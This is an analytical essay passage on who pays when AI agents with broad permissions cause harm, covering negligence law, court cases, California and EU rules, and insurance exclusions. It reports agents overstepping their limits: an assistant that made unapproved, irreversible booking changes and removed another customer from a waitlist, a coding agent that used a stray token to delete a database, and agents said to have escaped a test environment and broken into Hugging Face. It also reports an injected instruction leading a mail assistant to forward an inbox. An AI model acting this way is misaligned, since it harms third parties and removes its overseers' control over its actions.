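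The deployer's customer usually has no contract with the builder, so it seeks compensation from the deployer, which promised the service. The deployer is generally still bound by that promise when its software causes the failure. If customers recover $300,000 from the deployer and the builder's liability is capped at $2,400, the deployer bears nearly all of the loss. It therefore has a strong reason to narrow the agent's permissions, while the builder, which chose the product's defaults, has almost none. Deployers often cap their own liability to business customers, so those customers bear part of the loss even though they had no say in the agent's setup.

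A stranger harmed by an agent has no contract with anybody involved. In August 2026, Australia's cyber security agency drew lessons from an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period (ASD, 2026). The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list. This helped complete the task its user had set, but the user had not explicitly approved it, and the assistant could not reverse it.

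The customer who lost the place could blame the user, the assistant's builder, or the company whose booking system let one customer's software change another's position. Each could have prevented the removal. But a missed class is worth perhaps $20, and the customer may not even learn that an agent was responsible. The customer also suffered no injury or property damage, and courts in common-law countries generally refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss, with some exceptions. Liability therefore gives none of the three much reason to prevent such harm, however often it happens.

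### What a careful firm would have done

A stranger harmed by an agent would usually claim negligence. California's general rule, restated in a legislative analysis of an AI bill, is that people are responsible for injuries to others that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill" (California Legislature, 2025). The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (the level of caution a court expects), and so caused a loss that the law compensates.

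*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that showing an agent has "gone rogue" is unlikely to be enough on its own. The claimant would also have to point to something reasonable the operator should have done to stop or limit the breach, or to deal with it afterwards.

A firm that gives an agent broad permissions may not escape liability by showing that most of its competitors do the same. An American appeals court rejected a similar defence in 1932, in *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather forecasts, which would have led a careful captain to seek shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and available device, and courts ultimately decide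 what care requires.

Security guidance can help a claimant make the same argument about permissions, because it shows that people in the field knew of the danger and had a remedy, which a defendant might otherwise dispute. If an assistant that only had to summarise mail forwarded someone's inbox to an attacker, the victim could point to OWASP's description of that attack and its advice to use a read-only login. OWASP's vaguer advice to grant the "minimum necessary" access would help less.

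The six cyber agencies' advice never to give an agent broad access is clear, but it is so far from common practice that a court might think following it goes beyond ordinary care. *The T.J. Hooper* allows but doesn't require a court to reject common practice. Courts judge a firm by what it could have known when it acted, so the agencies' guidance of May 2026 carries little weight for a loss in April. Following guidance doesn't guarantee a defence either, since a court can decide that the guidance was too lax.

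### Putting a price on care

Hand turned this reasoning into a formula in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. A firm should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution makes the accident less likely without ruling it out, P stands for the reduction in probability.

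Suppose that it would cost $3,000 a year to scope an agent's token, which means limiting what the token allows. The narrower token would cut the yearly chance of a $500,000 loss from 2% to 0.2%. It would therefore avoid an expected loss of

(0.02 − 0.002) × $500,000 = $9,000

a year. That is three times its cost, so by this test a firm that keeps the broad token is negligent.

The result depends on figures that nobody has measured well. If the narrow token also delayed work worth $7,000 a year, its full cost would be $10,000 and the firm could reasonably keep the broad one. The firm could also reasonably keep the broad token if the starting chance of an accident were only 0.6%, because the same tenfold reduction would then avoid only $2,700 a year in expected harm. Public incident records don't give the true rate of accidents per agent. In practice, judges and juries weigh the costs and risks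 roughly and seldom calculate them.

The formula also doesn't favour narrow permissions over other precautions. Suppose a separate backup costs $1,000 a year and would reduce the loss from $500,000 to $50,000. With the backup in place, the narrow token avoids only $900 a year in expected losses and is no longer worth $3,000. Liability for deleted data may therefore lead companies to improve backups and add ways to undo a deletion, like the 48-hour recovery that Railway introduced, while leaving permissions as broad as before. The case for narrowing is stronger when an agent can leak private mail or send money to a thief, because a backup doesn't help with either.

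### When the builder bears only part of the loss

The Hand formula counts the whole loss, whoever bears it. A builder deciding what to spend counts only the part it expects to pay. If its contract leaves it a quarter of the loss, the narrow token saves it $2,250 a year and costs $3,000, so it has no financial reason to supply one. It would have to bear at least a third of the loss before the token paid for itself. Caps, failed claims and a lack of money to pay damages also reduce what the builder saves:

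| What the builder expects to pay | Its yearly saving from the narrow token | Is the token worth $3,000 to it? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole $500,000 | $9,000 | Yes |
| A quarter of the loss | $2,250 | No |
| No more than a $50,000 cap | $900 | No |
| The whole loss, but claimants win only half the time | $4,500 | Yes |
| The whole loss, but it has only $100,000 | $1,800 | No |

If the builder bears a quarter of the loss and the deployer bears the rest, the narrow token would save the deployer $6,750 a year. The deployer could pay the builder $3,000 to supply one, and both would gain. But the deployer has to realise that its token is too broad, which PocketOS's founder did not, and find a builder willing to make the change for one customer.

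Narrowing permissions costs much less per customer when a platform does it for everyone. Suppose a hosting platform spends $300,000 a year to give 1,000 customers narrow tokens by default. At $300 per customer, even a platform that bears only a quarter of each loss would save much more than it spends. Liability is therefore more likely to change the defaults of large platforms than those of builders who would have to adjust each customer's agent separately.

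Claimants can also fail if they can't prove that narrower permissions would have prevented the loss. The defendant can reply that the agent would have done the same damage another way. This argument is serious if the agent can run any command and search for other credentials, as at PocketOS, but much weaker for a mailbox assistant that has only one way to send mail.

A builder is judgment-proof if it can't pay a damages award or is out of a court's reach. Steven Shavell, a legal economist, showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a builder that can't pay has too little reason to be careful, because it ignores any loss larger than its assets. A startup with $100,000 in assets has the same incentive to avoid a $500,000 accident as a $100,000 one. An anonymous developer who releases a free agent tool may never face a claim. The deployer is usually easier to find, and victims can sue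 it instead if they can show that it chose or configured the tool carelessly.

### Two American cases on who answers for an agent

Two American cases address whether a company can avoid responsibility for what its automated system does. They concern discrimination and unauthorised computer access, so neither directly decides who pays when an agent with broad permissions destroys data.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, people who were never customers of the software company Workday are suing it. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's applicant-screening platform and was rejected each time. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. US employment discrimination law covers "any agent" of an employer, which in this legal sense means someone who acts on the employer's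 behalf and under its control.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was the employers' agent and that its tools had a discriminatory effect. In her reading, the software did more than mechanically apply the employers' criteria and was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

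The case has grown since then, but the court has not ruled that Workday discriminated. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let other applicants join the age discrimination claim. *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that she refused Workday an early appeal this July. *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined, and that on 10 November Workday asked her to dissolve that group and refuse a class action that could cover millions. She plans a hearing on the class action in March.

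Chang argues that liability should depend on how much the software influences the decision. A vendor would be the employer's agent if its product scored or rejected applicants, but not if it only supplied a database. Chang thinks an employer keeps enough control over Workday if it can switch features off, audit results and overrule individual decisions, even though it can't see how Workday scores applicants.

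If courts applied similar reasoning outside employment law, a builder whose agent acts alone would be easier to sue than one whose agent drafts something for a person to approve. That would reward builders for limiting autonomy. But Workday's latest defence could encourage builders to leave permissions to the customer. Workday argues that each employer configures and uses its platform differently, so one case can't resolve everyone's claims. A builder could make the same argument about a product with many optional settings, but not about one with a single fixed configuration.

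The outcome of *Amazon v. Perplexity* depended on who "accesses" a website when an agent uses it. Perplexity's Assistant, part of its Comet browser, can shop on Amazon through a user's account. Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, and in March 2026 won a temporary order barring the Assistant from its site. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned that order on 4 August.

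Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Those servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that the user, with the agent's help, was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity under either law.

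The ruling is not a final judgment, and it leaves contract and tort claims open. The court noted that the result might be different for an agent that has more autonomy or contacts a website's servers directly. This gives builders some reason to keep the user in charge and to run agents through the user's own computer and login, with whatever access that login allows.

### California's AB 316 and SB 813

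Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Mondaq describes the rule as "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, according to the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*.

Suppose a contractor's coding agent finds a token in an unrelated file and deletes a stranger's records. The contractor can't escape liability by saying the agent acted on its own. The contractor can argue that nobody could have predicted the search for a token, though this becomes less convincing with each published account of an agent doing the same. It can also blame the agent's builder or the platform that issued the token. If the builder ends up with a quarter of the loss after the defendants have settled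 their shares, its incentive is as weak as under the contract in the earlier example.

SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, would originally have given certified developers a protection in court that the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". An early version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have created a presumption that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its AI at the time of the injury. The injured person would have needed evidence to overcome that presumption.

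Legislators dropped that protection. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, makes an audit under the law's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that AI caused harm. An audited developer can show the audit to the court, but gets no immunity or presumption in its favour. Because the scheme is voluntary, skipping the audit doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

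If auditors tested the agent's credentials and found them narrow, the audit would support the builder's claim to have been careful. It would help the injured person instead if the auditors had warned about a broad token and the builder kept it. How audits affect permissions depends on standards that don't exist yet, and the state agency in charge has until January 2028 to set its criteria for auditors. The law defines the audits by the controls a system needs to comply with state law, so an audit might never examine an agent's tokens.

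The enacted law gives developers less reason to seek an audit than the original version would have. But a presumption based on a certificate like AIUC-1 could have protected a vendor that had chosen a broad scope for its own audit or widened the agent's permissions afterwards. Under the enacted law, a court can consider what the agent was able to do on the day of the loss, even if the vendor has a certificate.

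### The EU's new product liability rules

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people for certain kinds of damage from a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. The directive counts software as a product. As corrected in May 2026, it covers products placed on the market or put into service on or after 9 December 2026. Member states have to write it into their own law, and some are behind. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft.

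Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for professional purposes. It covers financial losses only when they result from one of these kinds of damage. Someone whose assistant deletes their family photographs can therefore claim, but a company whose agent deletes its production database cannot, and neither can the customer who lost a place at the gym.

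**A broad default might be a defect.** Suppose someone buys an assistant to find duplicate photographs. By default it can permanently delete anything in the owner's cloud storage, and it mistakenly deletes ten years of pictures. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts have to consider its design, its foreseeable use, the products it connects to and any relevant cybersecurity requirements. The owner could argue that the assistant only needed to mark duplicates for review, and that a default that lets one mistake cause a permanent loss is an unsafe design.

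The manufacturer could reply that people buy such an assistant because it deletes things, and that its instructions explained the setting. If the owner points to a rival product that requires confirmation first, the manufacturer can answer that under the directive a better product on the market doesn't by itself make this one defective. It might also argue that the owner clicked "always allow", since the owner's own fault can reduce or eliminate the award. The owner could then cite evidence on approval fatigue to show that the manufacturer should have expected that click. The owner's argument about design seems strong to me for a tool with one simple job, but much weaker for a general coding agent whose buyer wants it to run commands.

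The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect is likely can also benefit from a presumption. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. A manufacturer only has to disclose evidence it has, so one that never logged its agent's tool calls may have little to hand over, and the claimant would have to rely on the other presumptions.

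The directive also closes several gaps that weaken negligence claims. A manufacturer can't use a contract to cap what it owes the injured person. It can't reduce its liability for a defective product because a third party contributed to the damage, for example an attacker who planted text for the agent to read. It also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect came from a later software update it controlled, which matters if an update loosens default permissions.

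Builders who can't be made to pay damages are also less of a problem. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the importer, and a firm that sells someone else's agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer. Free open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, which probably covers many hobbyists' agent tools. But a company that builds such a tool into a commercial product may still be liable, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The company therefore has a reason to check what the tool can do.

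Other European rules may reach further. Italy's Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, gives people harmed by AI a rebuttable presumption of causation and access to evidence, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. In Britain, the Law Commission opened a consultation in October on treating software and AI as products, but its final report isn't due until late 2027.

### Strict liability and its critics

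Scholars disagree about whether to extend strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. Shavell gave one of the main arguments for it in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Both rules encourage firms to take precautions, but strict liability also gives them a reason to consider how often they carry out the risky activity. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has taken the precautions has no such reason.

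In the token example, each agent run by a careful firm still has a 0.2% chance a year of causing a $500,000 loss, which is an expected loss of $1,000 a year. Others bear that loss under negligence, but under strict liability the firm pays it and has to consider whether each agent is worth running. The firm also has to decide which precautions are worthwhile, and it usually knows more than a judge about the cost of narrowing permissions.

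Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for strict liability for advanced AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would add punitive damages in some cases where the harm was limited but could have been a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. He is concerned with catastrophe, so his argument applies less directly to deleted bookings. Punitive damages for near misses could still matter for permissions, because an agent with an administrator's token may do little damage on one occasion and enormous damage on the next.

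Ryan Abbott, another law professor, worries that strict liability would discourage useful automation. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), he argues that when a computer is safer than the person it replaces, courts should judge its mistakes under negligence rules. Otherwise a firm might keep a more dangerous human worker because the law treats that worker's accidents more leniently. Polinsky and Shavell raise a broader objection in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They argue that for widely sold products, reputation and regulation already encourage safety, while the cost of lawsuits raises prices and deters buyers who would have benefited.

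Members of the European Parliament have the same disagreement over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

Strict liability would deter fewer useful agents if builders could make them safer cheaply. A builder can give a mail summariser a read-only login and keep selling it, so the rule would mostly discourage versions with broader permissions. An agent that traces and repairs faults across live systems can't do its job with read-only access. Its builder would have to charge more, restrict the product or withdraw it, and some customers would lose an agent that was worth its risks.

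Strict liability also makes no difference to losses that the law doesn't cover. A claim under the EU directive doesn't require carelessness, but a company can't use the directive to claim for a deleted production database. To protect that company, lawmakers would have to cover more kinds of loss or restrict liability caps in business contracts. Either change would shift more of the loss to builders and give them more reason to ship narrow defaults, even under an ordinary negligence rule.

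## Do insurance terms reward narrow permissions?

A firm that may have to pay for damage its AI agent causes can insure against that loss. If the insurer charges every customer the same price and asks no questions, the firm has less reason to be careful, because the insurer bears most of the loss. An insurer that charges less for agents with narrow permissions, or refuses to cover agents with broad ones, gives the firm a reason to narrow its agent's permissions before anything goes wrong.

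No published policy form or questionnaire appears to tie price or cover to what an agent's credentials allow it to do. Since January 2026, many US insurers have prepared to exclude AI losses, while others sell cover for particular failures such as false output.

### How a policy could change an agent's design

Before offering cover, an insurer can ask, for example, whether any agent can delete production data and whether the backups sit in a separate account. Answering these questions may lead a deployer to discover an access token it had forgotten. The insurer can also set conditions in the policy, such as paying for a mistaken transfer only if a person approved it. It can offer a lower premium to firms with narrow permissions, or refuse to insure an agent that holds an administrator's login.

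In the token example from the discussion of negligence, a narrow token cut the yearly chance of a $500,000 loss from 2% to 0.2%, which lowered the expected yearly loss from $10,000 to $1,000. An insurer that can tell which firms use narrow tokens could charge them about $9,000 a year less.

Now suppose the insurer can't tell which customers have narrow tokens, and half of them do. It has to charge everyone at least the average expected loss of $5,500. A firm that narrows its token still pays $5,500, so the insurance gives it no reward. Firms with narrow tokens may stop buying, since they pay $5,500 to cover an expected loss of $1,000, and the price then rises for everyone who stays.

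The insurer also needs enough claims to work out the right discount. With 100 customers of each kind, it would expect two losses a year from the broad group and one every five years from the narrow group. But the broad group would have about a 13% chance of no losses in a given year, so a year of claims might not show any difference. With 1,000 customers of each kind, the insurer would expect 20 losses a year from the broad group and two from the narrow group, and the difference would be clear.

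Few insurers have that many comparable agents, and the models change while insurers wait. Claims are also hard to investigate. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents* gives the example of OpenClaw, an agent that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Reconstructing what the agent did and why was not straightforward, which the article attributes to thin audit trails and to the way an agent may behave differently each time it runs.

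Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that insurers could price coverage for agents before they have a long record of claims, as cyber insurers did by listing what each customer had at risk and estimating the cost of hypothetical incidents. He would make an agent's permissions a main factor in the price, including whether it can move money, write to outsiders or change live systems. A discount for narrow permissions based on such estimates could come years before one based on claims, but a rival insurer could more easily dismiss it as guesswork.

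### The January 2026 exclusions

Most US businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which covers claims by outsiders for injury, property damage and some harms from publishing, such as defamation. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that many insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements, or amendments, for harm "arising out of" generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of each:

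| Form | Where it applies | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | The general liability cover as a whole | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Only the cover for personal and advertising injury | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

These forms probably matter less for excessive agency than the attention they have received suggests. General liability insurance suits physical harm, and Zhu notes that it is a poor fit for purely financial loss from bad digital output. If an agent deleted a company's bookings, the policy might well not cover the loss even without an exclusion. The forms matter more if an agent controls machinery or sends defamatory messages.

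Some insurers have gone further. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, W. R. Berkley proposed to bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including claims over products that merely incorporate it. One of Berkley's "absolute" exclusions applies to insurance for directors, for people who manage others' money, and for errors and omissions. Errors and omissions insurance pays when a client loses money because of a firm's faulty service, so a software company might claim on it if its agent deleted customers' records and they sought compensation.

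*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 threats from AI. It judges that this Berkley form excludes 39 of the threats and the ISO forms only three. The ISO count includes only what the published wording directly captures, and the paper warns that insurers could read "arising out of" much more broadly. The National Law Review similarly says that AI may not have to be the only cause of a loss for the exclusion to apply.

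None of these descriptions distinguishes between a read-only agent and one with an administrator's token. Narrowing an agent's permissions reduces a firm's losses but doesn't restore its insurance cover.

### Filings and policies

The figures on adoption mostly count filings with state regulators. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that 2,369 generative AI exclusion records were in force across 49 states by mid-2026, but these are records in state filings, not policies as the title suggests. A single filing could affect thousands of customers or none, depending on how often the insurer uses the form.

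Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April. But AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence for assessing AI risk, told Hinton (2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*), "Just because it's filed doesn't mean that it's been implemented." Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, expects the rise in filings to lead to adoption soon.

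Research by the insurance broker Willis comes closer to showing which terms insurers use. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that Willis found professional liability insurers had moved from not mentioning AI to either covering it explicitly or excluding it absolutely between January 2025 and January 2026. Rosanes doesn't give the number of policies in each group. In April, the law firm Jones Day still maintained in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) that many traditional policies cover AI losses, but it expected exclusions to spread at renewal.

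Kenneally also says that many companies have lost cover without realising it. A firm that hasn't read the exclusion in its renewal document can't take it into account when setting up its agents.

### When the agent uses a valid login

Cyber insurers, by contrast, have generally moved toward affirmative cover for AI, meaning that the policy expressly includes the risk. According to Infosecurity Magazine, leading insurers now offer endorsements stating that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure. This cover often comes with a sublimit, a lower cap for one kind of loss. In the magazine's illustration, a firm with $5 million of cyber cover might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim.

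The endorsement also helps only if there was a security failure. Cyber policies typically respond to unauthorised access, malicious code or an attack that overloads a system. Suppose that a firm's coding agent finds the firm's own token and uses it to delete a database, as happened at PocketOS. The firm would have trouble fitting the loss into any of these categories:

- **Unauthorised access:** the insurer can argue that the token was genuine and that the agent was working for the firm. The firm can reply that nobody had authorised the agent to use that token. The result may depend on whether the policy's definition covers only outsiders or also an insider who exceeds his authority.
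- **Malicious code:** an ordinary delete command is not malware, and nobody wrote it to cause harm.
- **Overloading:** the hosting service received one request and carried it out.

Some policies also cover "system failure", which doesn't require an attacker. But the insurer could say that no system had failed, because the hosting service carried out a valid request. The outcome would again depend on the policy's definition.

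The firm might have cover for its customers' claims but not for the cost of rebuilding its own data. If customers claim for lost bookings, the firm's errors and omissions policy could pay, since they lost money through a faulty service. However, Leung and colleagues warn that such policies often exclude or under-insure AI that a firm builds for itself.

A planted instruction is a harder case. In OWASP's mailbox example, the attacker never logs in, because the assistant forwards the mail with its own valid credentials. Leung and colleagues treat it as unsettled whether this counts as unauthorised access to a computer system. They still expect cyber insurance to remain the main cover for many such attacks, partly because it has come to cover new kinds of attack before. Zhu proposes a clause barring insurers from refusing such a claim solely because nobody broke into the network.

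A firm that gives an agent broad access may therefore have the least cover for the damage that access makes possible. This would be a strong reason to narrow permissions if firms knew about the gap, but a firm is likely to learn about it only when it makes a claim.

### Two sides of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents developed by OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face said it had contained the breach. Stewarts uses the incident to compare how typical insurance policies would treat the victim of such an attack and the company whose agents carried it out.

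The victim's cyber policy would normally cover unauthorised access, whether the intruder was a person or a program. It could pay for the investigation, data restoration and lost income, and perhaps for claims by the victim's customers. Insurers have not widely adopted AI exclusions that would prevent this, and Stewarts expects brokers and customers to resist them because such exclusions could make cyber insurance nearly worthless.

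The operator has a harder time getting coverage. Its own cyber policy won't automatically cover an attack on somebody else. It might if it includes system failure, but a system failure is hard to show when the agent has been acting outside the operator's systems. Errors and omissions insurance generally requires a wrongful act by the operator, such as failing to take reasonable steps to contain the agent. General liability insurance might cover claims by strangers, but insurers are adding AI exclusions to these policies.

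Many policies also exclude intentional harm. An agent can carry out what looks like a deliberate attack even though nobody at the company wanted one. Stewarts argues that policyholders should insist that intent is a human state of mind, and expects disputes to depend on how people instructed and supervised the agent. Records of the agent's access and who approved it would then be useful evidence for one side or the other.

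The insurer and the customer could also disagree about how many events took place, since agents can take thousands of actions in one attack. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 million per event after the customer pays the first $100,000, and the losses total $3 million. If everything counts as one event, the insurer pays $1 million. If there were three events costing $1 million each, it pays $900,000 for each, or $2.7 million in total, unless the policy also has a lower yearly limit. If there were 30 events costing $100,000 each, it pays nothing.

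This division of cover gives the operator more reason to narrow its agents' permissions, because the gaps in its insurance leave it to pay more of any damages it owes. Refusing the victim's claim would not make those agents safer, since a victim can't narrow the permissions of another company's agents. Once the victim's insurer has paid, it can generally also sue the operator in the victim's place. The insurer can afford a long lawsuit, but it gains little from one if the operator can't pay the damages.

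### What specialist insurers offer

A few companies now sell insurance designed for AI. Public descriptions of their policies mostly define cover by the kind of failure rather than by what the agent can access, even though these insurers seem the most likely to link price to permissions.

Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers losses from model errors and agent failures, and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. Testudo, also backed by Lloyd's, began insuring mid-sized businesses the same month. AIUC offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to the AIUC-1 audit. Leung and colleagues judged that AIUC's public materials affirmed cover for 44 of their 55 threats, Armilla's for 30 and Testudo's for 22. These figures are an upper bound because they rest largely on marketing descriptions, which may leave out conditions in the policies.

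Under Munich Re's aiSure, by contrast, a company that sells an AI model promises its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re backs the promise. If a fraud detector's accuracy falls below the agreed threshold, for example, the customer receives a payment. This gives the seller a reason to keep the model accurate, but not to narrow its permissions. A model could meet its accuracy target every month while holding a token that lets it delete the company's records.

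Of these products, AIUC's comes closest to rewarding narrow permissions, because some of the controls in its standard concern an agent's access. Fortune (2025) reported that the company wanted to create financial incentives to reduce the risks of using agents. But AIUC doesn't appear to have published a premium table showing that a read-only agent costs less to insure than one with write access, and a certified agent can still have broad access.

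Harbor, a San Francisco startup that raised $10 million in October, has a more direct plan. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) says Harbor wants to monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad calls before they take effect, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Such a company would see the tool calls, so it could base its prices on what an agent actually does, and it would lose money if it let too much through. But this is a startup's plan, and monitoring calls doesn't by itself remove an unused permission.

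Leung and colleagues also conclude that the products they examined "do not appear to price configuration risk directly". They were discussing agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, which Parkinson and colleagues would forbid. Leung and colleagues argue that a firm should remove one of the three before seeking insurance, and that insurers should treat the combination as a reason to impose conditions or decline a customer.

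Insurance cover also corresponds poorly to how often losses occur. In a companion study that Leung and colleagues describe, researchers matched the 55 threats to 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products explicitly covered model drift, where a model's accuracy declines as the world changes, but the researchers found no recorded incidents of it. Only three explicitly covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may go unreported because a firm can fix a declining model quietly. But the mismatch suggests that insurers are not yet designing products around incident records, which makes a discount for narrow permissions less likely in the short term.

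Insurers sometimes make AI cover conditional. According to AI Central, QBE has an endorsement that covers fines under the EU's AI Act if the customer can show it followed the Act's governance requirements. Infosecurity Magazine says policy renewals are turning into audits of how a firm manages AI, and advises customers to ask whether documents such as a tool inventory will affect the price. An insurer that collected those inventories could begin to base premiums on the tools a customer uses, but to base them on permissions, it would also need to know what each tool's credentials allow.

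### The example of multi-factor login

People who expect insurers to improve AI security often point to multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. As ransomware claims grew, many cyber insurers began to require it before offering or renewing a policy. An insurer could similarly refuse to cover an agent whose login lets it delete both a database and its backups.

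The precedent is better evidence that insurers can spread a control than that the control reduced losses. Leung and colleagues cite research by Talesh on how cyber insurers act as de facto regulators by turning disputed risks into standards for their customers, but a standard can spread this way without making anyone safer. According to Zhu's summary of earlier studies, insurance may improve how firms manage risk or may just transfer poorly understood losses, depending partly on a policy's wording, exclusions and pricing. To measure the effect of an insurer's demand, researchers would have to compare similar firms that did and did not face it, since firms that readily adopt a control may have been more careful to begin with.

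Multi-factor login is also easier for insurers to demand than narrow permissions. An insurer can ask every customer whether remote logins require a second factor, and the right answer is the same for a law firm and a car-rental company. But the right permissions depend on the agent's task. A missing permission can also stop an agent's work, while entering a second factor takes an employee a few seconds.

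Kenneally argues that the usual cyber controls address the wrong problem. Multi-factor login can confirm who someone is, but not whether an AI system's decision is within its authority. She examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and found that standard controls against break-ins would not have helped in 329 of them (92%) and would have helped only partly in the other 28.

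Her company would benefit if insurers accepted this conclusion. The incidents also include fabricated legal citations and discrimination, which narrow permissions wouldn't prevent, so the 92% figure doesn't estimate the share of agent losses that better access limits could avoid. But her point about authority applies directly to an agent that misuses a valid token.

The analogy with multi-factor login would work better if insurers asked about a few dangerous powers instead of whether a firm follows least privilege. They could ask whether any agent can delete production data without a second person's approval, whether it can pay a new recipient, and whether it can reach the backups. These questions have yes-or-no answers that an insurer can check against the settings of the service that grants the access. Many smaller excess permissions would remain, as they do when insurers require multi-factor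 login.

### One fault, thousands of claims

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 loss caused by an agent. The insurer expects about 100 claims a year, costing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the number of claims will almost always fall between 70 and 130, so the insurer can collect a little more than $10 million in premiums and be fairly confident of paying every claim.

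Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update causes the same loss at every one of them. The average cost is still $10 million a year. But in most years the insurer pays nothing, and in a bad year it owes $1 billion. An insurer that had set aside $20 million, twice its average yearly claims, would fail in a bad year.

One AI failure can cause losses at many insured firms at once, which is known as correlated loss. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. Some insurers exclude such events. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses of many insured firms when one model fails, and they expect insurers to lower coverage limits for failures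 at a model provider or exclude them.

Insurers may already hold much of this risk without having priced it. AIUC's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), whose co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is "silent", meaning policies neither include nor exclude it. AIUC sells explicit cover for agents, so it stands to gain if people worry about silent cover. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) describes the same problem, with unmodelled risk concentrated around a few model providers.

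Each deployer can limit its share of a correlated loss. It can't repair the provider's model, but it controls what a faulty model can do in its own systems. If narrower permissions reduced the loss at each of the 10,000 firms from $100,000 to $10,000, the bad year would cost the insurer $100 million instead of $1 billion. That is still a large loss, but more insurers could survive it. An insurer therefore has a reason to value narrow permissions beyond the saving on ordinary claims.

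Shared default permissions can create the same problem. If a popular hosting platform gives every customer an account-wide token by default, a model that tends to misuse such tokens can cause similar deletions at many firms at once. An insurer worried about correlated loss should ask which platforms its customers use as well as which models.

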